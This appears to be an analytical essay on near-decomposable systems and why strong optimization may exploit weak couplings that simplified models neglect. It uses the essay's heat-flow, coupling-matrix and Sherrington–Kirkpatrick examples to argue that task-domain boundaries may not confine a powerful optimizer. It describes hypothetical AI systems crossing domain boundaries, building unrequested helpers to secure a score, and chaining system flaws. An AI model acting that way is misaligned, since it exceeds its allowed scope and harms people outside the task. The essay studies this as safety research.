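# Strong optimization and the weak couplings that simplified models neglect

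## Weakly coupled systems, typical states and optimization

The parts of a weakly coupled system affect one another, but only slightly compared with what goes on inside each part. A building with thick walls between its rooms is weakly coupled with respect to heat, and a firm whose departments seldom talk to each other is weakly coupled with respect to information. Scientists and engineers usually study such systems part by part and leave out the small cross-effects, which makes little difference for most purposes.

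Optimization, the search for a state that scores high on some objective, may make that habit less safe. States that score very high are rare, and people have seldom checked their simplified descriptions against them. Engineers have long faced a version of this problem in design. It also matters for AI safety, where developers would like to give a powerful system one task and rely on the task's boundaries to keep the system within it.

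### Near-decomposability

A *coupling* is an effect that the state of one part of a system has on another part. The economist Herbert Simon gave the classic account of weakly coupled systems in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), starting with the example of a gas. In a thin gas, the forces between molecules are so much weaker than the forces holding each molecule together that a physicist can treat the molecules as independent. As the gas gets denser, this becomes only a first approximation. A better one treats the gas as *nearly decomposable*, Simon's term for a system in which the interactions within each part are strong and those between parts are "weak, but not negligible".

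Simon's main example is a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. Several days later, the whole building is at almost one temperature.

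To put this into mathematics, let r_ij be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference between them. The coefficient is zero where two cubicles share no wall, large where they share a partition, and small where a room wall stands between them. If one lists the cubicles room by room, the large coefficients fall into square blocks along the diagonal of the matrix, and no entry outside the blocks exceeds some small number ε. An invented case with two rooms, A and B, of two cubicles each looks like this, with ε = 0.01:

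| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0 |
| **B1** | 0 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

Suppose a coefficient of 1 changes a cubicle's temperature by one degree per hour for each degree of difference. The gap between two cubicles in the same room then halves about every 21 minutes, while the gap between the two room averages takes about 69 hours to halve. If room A starts 10 degrees warmer than room B, an analyst who sets ε to zero will overestimate the gap between the rooms by a tenth of a degree after one hour and by about eight degrees after a week.

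Simon's two general propositions are that each part behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run, and that it depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Once temperatures have evened out across the cubicles in each room, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. Ando and Simon had proved the general result earlier, in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961). They showed that in the limit of small ε such a system amounts to a set of independent subsystems plus one aggregate system with a single variable for each subsystem.

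*Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) studies how good the approximation is for a given ε in systems that move at random from state to state. The error depends on the largest coupling between parts, on how strongly each part is coupled internally, and on how sensitive each part's own behaviour is to small changes in its coefficients, so a small ε does not guarantee a small error.

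Simon concedes that very few imaginable systems are nearly decomposable, and that how few depends on how small ε must be. He argues that they are nevertheless common in nature, but allows that they may only seem common because people fail to notice or understand complex systems without this structure.

### What a weak-coupling approximation leaves out

A *weak-coupling approximation* drops the small effects between parts, or keeps only their average. Setting ε to zero does the first, and hanging one thermometer in each room does the second. People use such approximations because tracking every interaction takes so much work. Two molecules of a thousand atoms each have a million cross-pairs of atoms, but Simon observes that a chemist studying how the molecules interact can generally ignore that detail. He generalizes this as the "empty world hypothesis": nearly everything is only weakly connected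 to nearly everything else, so a tolerable description can omit almost all the possible interactions. Separable parts also make searching faster, as in Simon's example of a safe whose ten dials a thief can set one at a time.

Physicists write the energy of a system and its surroundings as the energy of each alone plus an interaction energy, which they may drop when it is small enough. It is small for a large body with short-range forces, because only the particles near the surface interact with the outside. In a cube with a thousand particles along each edge, about 0.6 percent are on the surface. *Statistical Mechanics and Thermodynamics at Strong Coupling* (2019), a review article, states that for a small object, the interaction energy must be negligible compared with the object's own energy at thermal equilibrium, the settled state in which a system left alone spends nearly all its time.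 A molecule dissolved in a liquid hardly ever meets that condition.

Mahler, Gemmer and Michel, in *Emergence of thermodynamic behavior within composite quantum systems*, require the root-mean-square interaction, √⟨I²⟩, to be far below the energy of either part in every state that the whole system can evolve into under the given constraints. This is stricter than a check at equilibrium, which covers only the usual states. The difference matters when an optimizer chooses the states. A guarantee for every reachable state would cover the optimizer's choices too, provided it cannot change the constraints, but such a guarantee is much harder to establish.

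The interaction energy changes from one arrangement of the particles to the next, so Rahbar and Stein (2025), in *A probabilistic approach to system-environment coupling*, treat it as a random variable. Where its distribution is close to normal, its mean and variance are enough to calculate how the coupling shifts the system's free energy, which determines the system's behaviour at equilibrium. The formulas they derived for the mean and variance agreed with simulations under both weak and strong coupling. This is usually enough for thermodynamics, but a search for extreme arrangements goes to the far ends of the distribution, which a good fit to the middle does little to constrain.

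### Typical and selected states

A *typical state* is the kind of state a system is usually in, or that a random draw would usually give. Typical states can be a tiny minority of the possible states and still account for nearly everything that happens. *Typicality, entropy and the generalization of statistical mechanics* (Corominas-Murtra, Hanel and Jizba, 2024) demonstrates this with repeated coin tosses. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, there are 2^100 possible sequences of 100 tosses. By the standard estimate, only about 2^47 of them are typical, with around 90 heads, which is roughly one sequence in 10^16. As the number of tosses grows, the probability of getting a typical sequence approaches one. In 1,000 tosses, the chance that at least 95 percent are heads is below 0.7 percent.

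The most likely single sequence in the 100-toss case is all heads, with a probability of about 1 in 38,000. It is not a typical sequence, and someone who repeats the 100 tosses a few dozen times will almost certainly never see it. But someone who wants heads and can choose any sequence will choose this one. It is then a *selected state*, one chosen because it scores high on some objective.

Corominas-Murtra and colleagues explain that probability concentrates in this way on a small set of typical states because the parts of the system interact weakly and are almost independent. They offer only preliminary proposals for systems without that property. When near-independence lets an analyst ignore the couplings, it therefore tends to let them ignore the unusual states too.

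### Measuring how strong a selection is

Selection can be weak or strong, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed measuring its strength, or *optimization power*, by how rare the outcome is. The measure is the base-2 logarithm of the total number of states divided by the number at least as good as the one achieved. If one state in a thousand is at least as good, the optimizer exerted about 10 bits. If one in a million is, it exerted about 20. Each additional bit halves the share of states that would have done as well.

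In a second essay, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky explained that the number depends on a ranking of the outcomes and on a baseline that fixes how likely each would be without optimization. The run of 100 heads is worth about 15 bits against the loaded coin and 100 bits against a fair one. Yudkowsky also accepts that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems. Readers of both essays objected that the measure ignores effort, so an exhaustive search would count as the most powerful method. The objection is correct, but it describes a limit of the measure more than a flaw, because bits describe only how unusual the result is. To account for effort, Yudkowsky suggested dividing the power by the resources used.

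The simplest way to exert a chosen number of bits is *best-of-n selection*, which means drawing n candidates at random, scoring them, and keeping the one that scores highest. Developers do this with language models by drawing many answers to one question and returning the one an automatic scorer rates highest. The winner lies, on average, at about the top 1/n of the candidates, so a thousand draws give about 10 bits and a million about 20. The model could have produced any of the returned outputs without selection, and Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that how well the method finds a rare output depends on that output's base probability and on the number of draws.

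Best-of-n is also a convenient test case because it can be described exactly. If all possible candidates are ranked by score, from u = 0 at the bottom to u = 1 at the top, a single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), which concentrates near u = 1 as n grows. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, note that at n = 64 about half of the winners already come from above the 99th percentile.

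Gui and colleagues use this formula to study errors in automatic scorers, but it holds for any bounded quantity that varies with rank, including the error of a weak-coupling approximation. Suppose an approximation is accurate everywhere except among the top one in 10,000 states by score. A random draw will almost never expose the fault. The best of 100 draws falls in the bad region about 1 percent of the time, and the best of 10,000 does so 63 percent of the time. In general, Gui and colleagues prove that a defect in the top fraction δ stays nearly invisible until the number of draws, n, is around 1/δ. Averaging over ordinary states would not reveal it. Such defects need not exist. When Gui and colleagues examined scorers on real pools of model answers, they found few cases in which more selection lowered the true quality, all of them in code generation.

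### Separate and joint optimum

Leaving out a coupling can also change which state looks best. Let a designer choose a number x for one part of a machine and a number y for another, so as to make this value as large as possible:

V(x, y) = 2x − x² + 2y − y² + 2cxy

The last term is the coupling, and c is its strength. A designer who ignores the coupling will set x = 1 and y = 1. This is the *separate optimum*, found by optimizing each part alone and combining the results. The *joint optimum* is the best state of the whole system, including the coupling. Here, for c between 0 and 1, it is x = y = 1/(1−c). With c = 0.1, x and y are both about 1.11, and the value is 2.22, compared with 2.20 at the separate optimum.

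Neglecting the coupling therefore reduces the value the designer achieves by about 1 percent. The loss is 2c²/(1−c), so halving a small c cuts it to roughly a quarter. When c is small and the problem is as smooth as this one, the approximation works well even at the optimum. At c = 0.9, however, the joint optimum has a value of 20 and the separate one only 3.8. Whether c counts as small depends on its size relative to the −x² and −y² terms, which lower the value as each part moves away from its own best setting, and not on its size relative to the total value. Adding a constant 1,000 to V would make the coupling look trivial beside the total, but it would not move either optimum or change the gap between their values.

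Sometimes the separate optimum is not feasible. If x and y are amounts of power from one supply that delivers 1.9 units, and two designers each plan on 1 unit, the machine cannot run. *DistributedDesignOptimizer* (Ellmaier, de Wit and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a familiar hazard of engineering that, without coordination, each subsystem may be optimal on its own while the whole system is suboptimal or infeasible. Aircraft wings are a standard case, because the span affects both the airflow and the structure. *Multidisciplinary Design Optimization*, a chapter in Martins and Ning's textbook on engineering design, explains that optimizing a wing's shape and structure simultaneously allows improvements that engineers cannot achieve by optimizing one after the other.

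The open question is whether an approximation that is good for typical states stays good for states selected by optimization. This matters for confining an optimizer to a task domain, the part of the world that the task is about. Such a domain looks self-contained because ordinary work inside it gains almost nothing from effects that cross its boundary. If the approximation holds under strong selection, a powerful optimizer has as little to gain from those effects as a weak one, and the boundary gives real assurance. If it fails, the best states for the task may depend on the neglected couplings, and years of experience with weaker optimizers that stayed inside the boundary would be poor evidence that a stronger one will.

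## The argument, premise by premise

The argument against relying on a domain's boundary has five premises about an optimizer with a task in a domain that people treat as self-contained. *In-domain effort* means search or work that changes only the domain's own variables and ignores effects across the boundary.

1. The evidence that the domain is self-contained comes from typical states.
2. Strong optimization returns states that are rare among typical ones.
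3. Some high-scoring states owe their score to effects that cross the boundary.
4. These states score higher than anything in-domain effort can reach.
5. The optimizer can find them at a cost it will pay.

If all five premises hold, the optimizer will choose a state that depends on something outside the domain, even though people who previously worked in the domain found nothing outside it worth using. The last three premises are enough to establish this dependence. The first two explain why experience with typical states would give no warning, but they do not show that high-scoring states of this kind exist. The couplings may matter as little in selected states as they do in ordinary ones.

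What follows from a false premise depends on which one it is:

| False premise | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The evidence comes from typical states | Some guarantee covers every state, and it limits what the optimizer can gain by crossing |
| Strong optimization returns rare states | The optimizer returns ordinary states, and past experience applies to it |
| Some high scores depend on effects across the boundary | Selected states are unusual, but the couplings contribute nothing to their score |
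| These states beat the best in-domain states | Crossing is possible but pointless |
| The optimizer can find and afford them | Better states exist and this optimizer misses them, though a stronger one may not |

### Evidence from typical states

Simon remarks that scientists constantly treat very complex subsystems as elementary, and that careful scientists usually do so without problems. Their success is evidence only for the conditions in which they achieved it.

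*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes how such a record can mislead. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimizes the measure. One cause the paper lists is "model insufficiency", in which someone learns a relationship that is roughly right in the region they observed, and selection then pushes the system to where it is no longer right. In machine learning, for example, a developer may fit a simple polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the data. Selecting on the fitted model then moves the system toward regions where those terms are large. Manheim and Garrabrant think this is common because people usually approximate complex systems from observations made before anyone optimized them.

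An invented machine illustrates the effect. Its output at every setting is x + 0.001x³, where x is the setting of one part and the cubic term comes from a neighbouring part that x disturbs. In ordinary use x stays below 1, so the cubic term adds less than 0.1% to x, which few operators would notice. It adds 10% at x = 10 and 1,000% at x = 100, where the output is 1,100 but a simple model without the cubic term predicts 100.

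Very precise measurements at low settings could have revealed the cubic term, but they would not help with what Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime, where the relationship itself is different beyond some point. Their example is the relationship between wind speed and height, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Someone could learn the relationship near the ground perfectly and still be wrong higher up.

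A coupling can also stay hidden because the variable behind it never changed. Manheim and Garrabrant model an agent who is rewarded according to a metric and finds a cause of that metric that was constant when the metric was chosen. They illustrate this with a possibly legendary story from colonial India, where the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Nobody farmed cobras before the bounty, so earlier records of dead cobras could not have shown how farming would affect the count.

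All of this supports the first premise where people have only experience to rely on. But Manheim and Garrabrant write about measures that diverge from goals, and they do not estimate how often a neglected term turns out to be large.

### Systems with a guarantee for every state

Some approximations have better support than experience. In Simon's building, the equations of heat flow limit the error for every possible arrangement of temperatures, including ones that have never occurred. Take the case with two rooms of two cubicles each and a coefficient of ε = 0.01 for the wall between the rooms. Let D be the difference between the warmest and the coldest cubicle at the start. Heat flow never widens that difference, so the wall never changes the temperature of a cubicle beside it by more than εD degrees per hour. Mixing within a room spreads the resulting error around without enlarging it.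 For every cubicle and every starting state, then, an analyst who ignores the wall makes an error after t hours of at most

ε × D × t

With D = 10 and t = 1, this is a tenth of a degree.

Suppose an optimizer can set the four starting temperatures anywhere between 15 and 25 degrees to make room B's average temperature after one hour as high as possible. If it ignores the wall, it will set both cubicles in room B to 25 and leave room A to chance. At worst, room A starts at 15, which lowers room B's average by about 0.05 of a degree. An optimizer that takes the wall into account will set room A to 25 as well, but this gains at most that 0.05 of a degree, however many arrangements it searches.

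The same reasoning works for any system with a uniform bound, meaning that the approximate score is within δ of the true score in every state. The state with the highest approximate score then has a true score at most 2δ below the best possible, because the approximate score is at most δ too low for the best state and at most δ too high for the chosen one. This limit does not depend on optimization power. Engineers planning a rocket's flight can leave out gravitational waves however hard they optimize the trajectory, because the effect is negligible on every trajectory the rocket could fly. Mahler and colleagues' condition on the interaction energy, which must hold in every reachable state, is a guarantee of this kind.

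The argument therefore works only if something breaks the bound or makes it too loose to be useful. Extreme inputs make the bound too loose, because it grows with D. If an optimizer puts a 1,020-degree furnace on one side of the wall, a 20-degree cubicle on the other side will start to warm at 10 degrees per hour.

A threshold can make even a tenth of a degree decisive. Suppose room B has a sprinkler that opens at 68 degrees and a heater that stops at 67.95. In-domain effort cannot open the sprinkler, but warming room A to 78 degrees will open it within an hour, and the size of the resulting flood does not depend on ε. At ordinary room temperatures, the same heat leak through the wall would have no visible effect.

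Amplifiers have a similar effect. The bound on the building depends on heat tending to even out. If some process in room B doubled every disturbance each hour, an error of a tenth of a degree would exceed 100 degrees after ten hours. The equations for such a process can be linear, so linearity alone doesn't keep errors small. Finally, the effects of many weak couplings can add up. A hundred walls like this one around a single cubicle would carry as much heat as one of the thin partitions inside a room.

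Real task domains usually contain some of these features. The transistors in a computer act as amplifiers and thresholds, and organizations have rules that take effect at a particular date or sum of money. Designers also use thresholds to suppress small effects, as when a digital circuit restores a slightly wrong voltage to a 0 or 1. This makes the circuit more reliable, but it also makes a coupling harder to see in normal operation, because the coupling has no visible effect until the disturbance is large enough to flip a bit.

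### What strong selection changes

Scott Garrabrant's essay *Optimization Amplifies*, summarized in *Alignment Newsletter #13* (Shah, 2018), supports the second premise. His main example uses a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of exceeding 4, so about 32 of a million draws will exceed it. Selecting the largest of the million, which amounts to about 20 bits of optimization, makes a value above 4 nearly certain, with only about a 2 in 10^14 chance of falling short.

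In another of Garrabrant's examples, an optimizer draws numbers evenly between 0 and 1 and keeps the one farthest from a target. The target is either 0.499 or 0.501. The probability that the winner lies above the target works out as follows:

| Number of draws | Target 0.499 | Target 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

The shift in the target makes hardly any difference with ten draws, but with a million it determines whether the winner is close to 1 or close to 0. The distance achieved is about 0.501 either way. A weak coupling can work like this shift. It may be too small to change the highest possible score, yet still determine which of two very different states achieves it.

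Garrabrant's point is about small probabilities and small errors in general. A state can have a rare score without being unusual in any other way. A program that puts 20 names in alphabetical order picks one arrangement out of 2.4 × 10^18, which is 61 bits of optimization. The computer gets no hotter than it would with the names in another order, and nothing outside it contributes to the result. Rarity matters to the argument only where the features that give a state its high score also take it outside the conditions people have checked.

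A system trained by strong optimization also does not necessarily optimize strongly itself. For example, training strongly optimizes a language model's parameters for predicting text, but the model does not search for text that is easy to predict.

Shah's newsletter also describes a case where strong optimization coped well with an error. OpenAI trained five neural networks to play the video game Dota 2 as a team, and a version with a serious bug in its code still learned to beat human players. From this and similar reports, Shah concludes that damaging one component of an AI system will probably make it perform worse and is unlikely to change its behaviour drastically. This is reasonable for faults that lower the score, since training can select for behaviour that works around them. The same reasoning does not cover a neglected coupling that raises the score, because training does not select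 against using it.

### Effects across the boundary

Eliezer Yudkowsky's notion of a *rich* domain bears on whether high-scoring states of the required kind exist. A domain is rich if people cannot search its strategies well enough to know all the best ones, and cannot easily use what they know of its workings to prove that some event is impossible. Chess played in a room is far richer than chess as a set of rules, where only legal moves affect the result. A player in a room could also annoy the opponent, bribe the referee, move a piece while nobody is looking, or make a badly designed circuit act as a radio and use it to get onto a nearby wireless network. On Yudkowsky's scale, even tic-tac-toe in a room is richer than go on paper.

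Yudkowsky thinks that almost all real-world problems are rich, or may be for all anyone knows. A more modest working version of this claim is that people should assume at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence will have strategies they cannot foresee.

Since richness depends on what people know, a domain is rich when they cannot rule out a surprising strategy, even if there is no good one to find. The chess list also mixes two kinds of omission. A bribe or a threat can strongly affect a game, but players leave such things out of their picture of chess because of rules and manners, regardless of the size of their effect. Only the improvised radio is a weak coupling in the physical sense. A boundary can thus fail because of a strong effect that everyone had agreed to disregard, and explaining this requires no mathematics about small ε.

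Simon gives another reason not to trust a boundary that looks solid. Parts of physical systems usually interact most with nearby parts, but nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong and very specific interactions over great distances.

Yudkowsky also proposed the hypothesis of *edge instantiation*: for most goals that people might write down for an advanced AI, the highest-scoring solution lies at an extreme they would find bizarre. For example, an AI that maximizes the number of smiling faces would make the faces microscopic to fit in more of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had described the mechanism in general terms in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), warning that if the objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* replies that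 this is not obviously true. Extreme values are likely if the optimizer pushes the variables in the objective to values that would not occur naturally, but perhaps not if those variables only need to take plausible values.

An optimizer has no reason to move a variable that doesn't affect its score, but even a very weak effect can be enough. Suppose the score is x + 0.001z, where z is outside the domain and can take any value from 0 to 100. The optimizer will set z to its limit of 100, even though this adds only 0.1 to the score. It would do the same if the coefficient were a billionth. If each unit of z also lowered the score by 0.002, the optimizer would leave z at 0.

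The heated building works the same way. If the people in room A prefer 18 degrees, an optimizer whose objective covers only room B will still raise room A to 25, because this saves room B about 0.035 of a degree. A uniform bound on what the optimizer gains from a coupling does not limit how much it changes outside its domain to get that gain, and those changes are what matter to people who hope that a boundary will confine an AI system. When the gain is this small, a small penalty on such changes would often prevent them.

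### Whether crossing wins, and whether the optimizer finds it

In-domain effort sometimes reaches the highest possible score. A student who can answer every question on a test gains no marks by bribing the examiner. But a limit on the score does not always remove the incentive to do more. In one of Yudkowsky's illustrations, an AI agent has to fill a cauldron, and its score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. Four buckets of water are enough. If the agent thinks this leaves a 0.1 percent chance of failure, it can reduce that to 0.01 percent by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron, which raises its expected score from 0.999 to 0.9999. The extra 0.0009 is a weak reason to build them, and a small penalty for doing so would outweigh it.

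The alignment researcher Nate Soares, quoted by a commenter on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, compares the search for states like these to breaking into a computer. A program may have a dozen flaws that cause no trouble in ordinary use, and an intelligent attacker may find all twelve and chain them together. If the chain works in only one order, that order is one of about 479 million possibilities. Testers who examine the flaws one at a time will not find it, and users will almost never trigger it by accident. An attacker who understands what each flaw does can work out the order without trying the others.

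Soares does not assume that an AI system would be hostile. Any powerful search through a large space can lead to strange combinations of conditions, because an objective often reaches its maximum at an extreme. The analogy shows that a searcher can find such combinations when they exist and it understands the parts. But in physical systems, the searcher may not know the couplings well enough, may need more resources to use them than it would gain, or may have no action that affects them.

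### Similar problems with other causes

Selection can also go wrong because of noise. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, the candidates with the highest scores tend to have large errors as well. If the goal and the error are independent and vary equally around zero, a candidate that measures 6 has an expected true value of only 3. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect, which leaves the optimizer with less than it selected for, as unavoidable with any inexact measure. When a high score comes from a neglected coupling, however, the score can be perfectly accurate, and the optimizer gets all of it by a route that the modelers left out.

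The microscopic smiling faces result from a badly specified goal, since nobody wanted them. But the best plan can cross the boundary even when the goal is right. Suppose a firm wants its server room kept at 20 degrees as cheaply as possible, and asks for exactly that. The cheapest plan may include turning down the heating in the office next door. One could call the goal incomplete because it left out the comfort of the people in the office, and in that broad sense every harmful crossing involves an incomplete goal. But a complete goal would not keep the optimizer inside the server room either. It would make the optimizer weigh the effects on the office and cross whenever that did more good than harm. People tend to rely on boundaries when they cannot write down a complete goal.

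Weak effects can also build up over time without any selection. If the two rooms of the heated building start at different temperatures that nobody selected, an analyst who ignores the wall will misjudge the temperature gap far more after a week than after an hour. Anyone can discover this error by measuring the temperatures after a week, but no amount of ordinary experience reveals an error that appears only in selected states.

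### The comparison with people

In his summary of Garrabrant's essay, Shah accepted the argument in the case of a superintelligence far smarter than humans, but objected that people optimize against one another all the time and societies survive it. He observed that humans seem fairly good at keeping each other in check, even without a deep understanding of how humans work. He suggested that people could perhaps preserve this balance step by step as AI systems become more powerful, though he said he was confused about the question overall.

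Rob Bensinger, who also writes about AI alignment, answered in the comments that software that must withstand ordinary human attackers already needs the same kind of approach as software that must withstand a superhuman one. He thought the main difference was that security failures usually do much less damage when the attacker is human. Shah agreed, but still expected that the AI systems people deploy would not look like a single agent optimizing for particular preferences, though he said he could not yet explain why.

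Human history supports both Shah and Bensinger to some extent. Fraud and burglary show that people find ways across boundaries that others took for granted, but a society can absorb the losses when those who defend the boundaries are about as capable as those who attack them. Shah's step-by-step approach depends on keeping that balance, so the means of checking AI systems would have to improve as fast as the systems do. Bensinger explains why a failure might be worse with a superhuman optimizer, but does not show that the balance would break before people had seen smaller failures and learned from them.

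A participant in the discussion of *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* later argued that a system uncertain about its goal would avoid strange and extreme states, because they tend to be good for only a few goals. Systems that learn from human conventions may also pick up human caution. This is a good reply where crossing the boundary leads to something bizarre, like a world full of tiny faces. It is weaker where crossing brings more money or computing time, because these are useful for almost any goal, so uncertainty about the goal gives a system little reason to avoid them.

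## Many small effects that an optimizer can make agree

Weak couplings can help determine which state is best if there are enough of them. Suppose N small effects each add or subtract ε. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel. Each contributes ε² to the variance of the total, so the total is typically about ε√N. If all the signs agree, the total is εN. A million effects of 0.001 typically add up to about 1 when their signs are random and to 1,000 when they agree.

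People who check neglected effects in typical states see a total of about ε√N, while an optimizer that controls the signs can get εN. The ratio is √N, so it grows with the number of effects that a description leaves out, and descriptions based on Simon's empty world hypothesis leave out almost all effects.

However, an optimizer can seldom set each sign separately, because a coupling usually depends on two choices, one in each part, and each choice affects many couplings. Whether the effects can all agree depends on the whole set of couplings.

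### Two subsystems with 10,000 choices each

Let subsystems A and B have 10,000 choices each, and let each choice take the value +1 or −1. A coin toss has fixed a preferred value for every choice. A choice adds 1 to the score at its preferred value and subtracts 1 otherwise. Every choice in A also interacts with every choice in B, which makes 100 million pairs, and each pair adds or subtracts 0.001. The score is

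V = Σ aᵢxᵢ + Σ bⱼyⱼ + 0.001 Σ Jᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ

where x and y are the choices in A and B, a and b are their preferred values, and Jᵢⱼ is the sign of the coupling between choice i in A and choice j in B. The first two sums are the in-domain total, and the last term is the coupling total.

In a random state, the in-domain total is typically about √20,000, or 141, from zero, and the coupling total is about 0.001 × √100,000,000, or 10, from zero. The couplings account for half a percent of the variance in the score, so an analyst would have good reason to drop them.

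The separate optimum gives every choice its preferred value and scores 20,000, the most that in-domain effort can achieve. The coupling total is still only about 10, because the preferred values are unrelated to the couplings.

If all the couplings are positive, the coupling total is 0.001 × X × Y, where X is the sum of the choices in A and Y is the sum in B. When the optimizer sets all 20,000 choices to +1, X and Y are both 10,000 and the coupling total is 100,000. About half the choices then differ from their preferred in-domain values, so the in-domain total drops to near zero. The joint optimum scores about 100,000, five times as much as the separate optimum.

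The couplings could be even weaker. At 0.0002 per pair, setting every choice to +1 would score about 20,000, which ties with the separate optimum. In a random state, these couplings would total about 2, compared with an in-domain total of 141.

### Couplings with random signs

If a coin toss also sets the sign of each coupling, a random state still has a coupling total of about 10. But no setting of the choices can make all the pairs agree, and the *norm* of the matrix J limits how far the total can rise. The norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can multiply the length of a list of numbers, where length means the square root of the sum of their squares.

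Any list of 10,000 values of ±1 has length 100. Multiplying such a list by J gives 10,000 sums of random signs, each typically about 100 in size, so the new list has length 10,000. J has made it 100 times longer. That is the factor for a list chosen without regard to J. For the best possible list it is twice as large, by a standard result on random matrices, so the norm is about 2√10,000 = 200. The coupling total is at most the length of x, times the norm, times the length of y, times the strength of each coupling:

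100 × 200 × 100 × 0.001 = 2,000

This bound allows x and y to be any lists of length 100. *Ground state energies of multipartite p-spin models* (Stojnic, 2025) derives a tighter bound for choices restricted to ±1, about 1,540 here. Even at that bound, only about 51 percent of the pairs would agree.

Two sets of couplings that look equally weak in typical states thus differ at least fiftyfold in how much an optimizer could get from them:

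| | All couplings positive | Random signs |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling total in a random state | about 10 | about 10 |
| Coupling total at the separate optimum | about 10 | about 10 |
| Largest possible coupling total | 100,000 | at most 2,000 |
| Score at the joint optimum | about 100,000 | about 20,000 |

The last figure is so low because, when the couplings have random signs, changing choices to exploit them loses more than it gains. At the separate optimum, moving a choice away from its preferred value loses 2, and the couplings to the other subsystem recover at most about 0.8, even for the choice they affect most. If the optimizer moves many choices at once, the couplings among those choices can recover up to 0.4 more per move, by the same norm argument. No combination of moves recovers its full loss, so the separate optimum, which an analyst would find by ignoring the couplings, is almost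 certainly the best state of the whole system too.

Mathematicians know the problem of maximizing the coupling total alone as the Gale–Berlekamp switching game. A player starts with a square array of plus and minus signs and flips whole rows and columns to make the sum as large as possible. *Patience of Matrix Games* (2012) notes that finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large array. The player can always reach about 800, because if the values in B are random, the couplings pull each choice in A one way or the other by about 0.08 on average, and following all 10,000 pulls gives about that total. *Geometric Variants of the Gale–Berlekamp Switching Game* (2024) lists as open whether a player can always reach n^(3/2) on a large n-by-n array, which would be 1,000 here.

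### Patterns that averages miss

Couplings can be dangerous in this way even when their signs differ. If 60 percent are positive and 40 percent negative, setting every choice to +1 gives a coupling total of about 20,000, enough to tie with the separate optimum. If more than 60 percent are positive, the aligned state scores higher than the separate optimum.

The total effect can reach the full 100,000 even when the couplings are split equally between positive and negative. Suppose a coin toss gives each choice a hidden sign, and the coupling between two choices is positive if their hidden signs match and negative if they differ. About half the couplings are then positive, and the average coupling is close to zero. But if the optimizer sets every choice to its hidden sign, all 100 million pairs contribute positively.

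Multiplying the signs of the four couplings between any two choices in A and any two in B would distinguish this pattern from random signs, though counting positive and negative couplings would not. With hidden signs the product is always positive, because each hidden sign enters twice. With random couplings it is negative half the time, and then no setting of the four choices can make all four pairs agree. Physicists call such a loop of couplings frustrated.

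Weak couplings can be approximated by setting them to zero or by keeping only their average. When all the couplings are positive, the first approximation misses the joint optimum, but the second finds it because the couplings act only through the totals X and Y. Simon described this aggregate dependence. Many real couplings work through a shared quantity. For example, every device on a power supply draws down the same voltage. When the couplings follow hidden signs, their average is near zero and both approximations fail.

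### The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model

In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, which physicists introduced in 1975 to study disordered magnets, weak couplings with random signs entirely determine the best state. *Large deviations in spin-glass ground-state energies* defines the model as N spins that each take the value +1 or −1, with a random coupling of mean zero and variance 1/N between every pair. Each pair contributes its coupling times the values of its two spins to the coupling total. The spins have no preferred values of their own, so the arrangement with the lowest energy is the one with the largest coupling total.

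With 10,000 spins, a typical coupling is about 0.01, and a random arrangement has a coupling total of about 71 in magnitude. The best arrangement reaches about 0.76 per spin, or 7,600 in total, a value that *A CLuP algorithm to practically achieve ~0.76 SK-model ground state free energy* (2025) approaches in practice. That is only 2 percent of what the couplings would yield if every pair could agree, but it is more than 100 times the typical total. These small couplings alone determine which arrangement achieves it.

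Random couplings matter here because nothing else acts on the spins. In the best arrangement, the other spins together pull each spin toward its value with an average force of about 1.5. In the two-subsystem example, each coupling is a tenth as strong, so the average pull could not exceed about 0.15, while each choice has a preference of strength 1. If those couplings were 0.01 instead of 0.001, their pull would be comparable to the preferences even with random signs. Whether a coupling is weak enough to ignore thus depends on how strongly each part is held to its own best setting, as it did for the smooth machine with two settings, x and y.

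Frustration also does not make good arrangements hard to find. *A Fully Polynomial Approximation Algorithm for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Model* (Herman, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that gets within a chosen fraction of the maximum in large systems. The work it requires grows with the square of the number of spins, about as fast as the number of couplings. A tenfold gain in accuracy takes ten times as much work. These figures exclude the work of computing certain functions that the algorithm uses, which are the same for every set of couplings.

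The guarantee relies on a condition called full support, which means roughly that the possible degrees of similarity between near-optimal arrangements form a range without gaps. Lopatto (2026), in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, proved there are no such gaps at any temperature below the model's critical point. H.-B. Chen then used this result to prove the zero-temperature version, which the algorithm needs.

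### Why gradual improvement can miss the joint optimum

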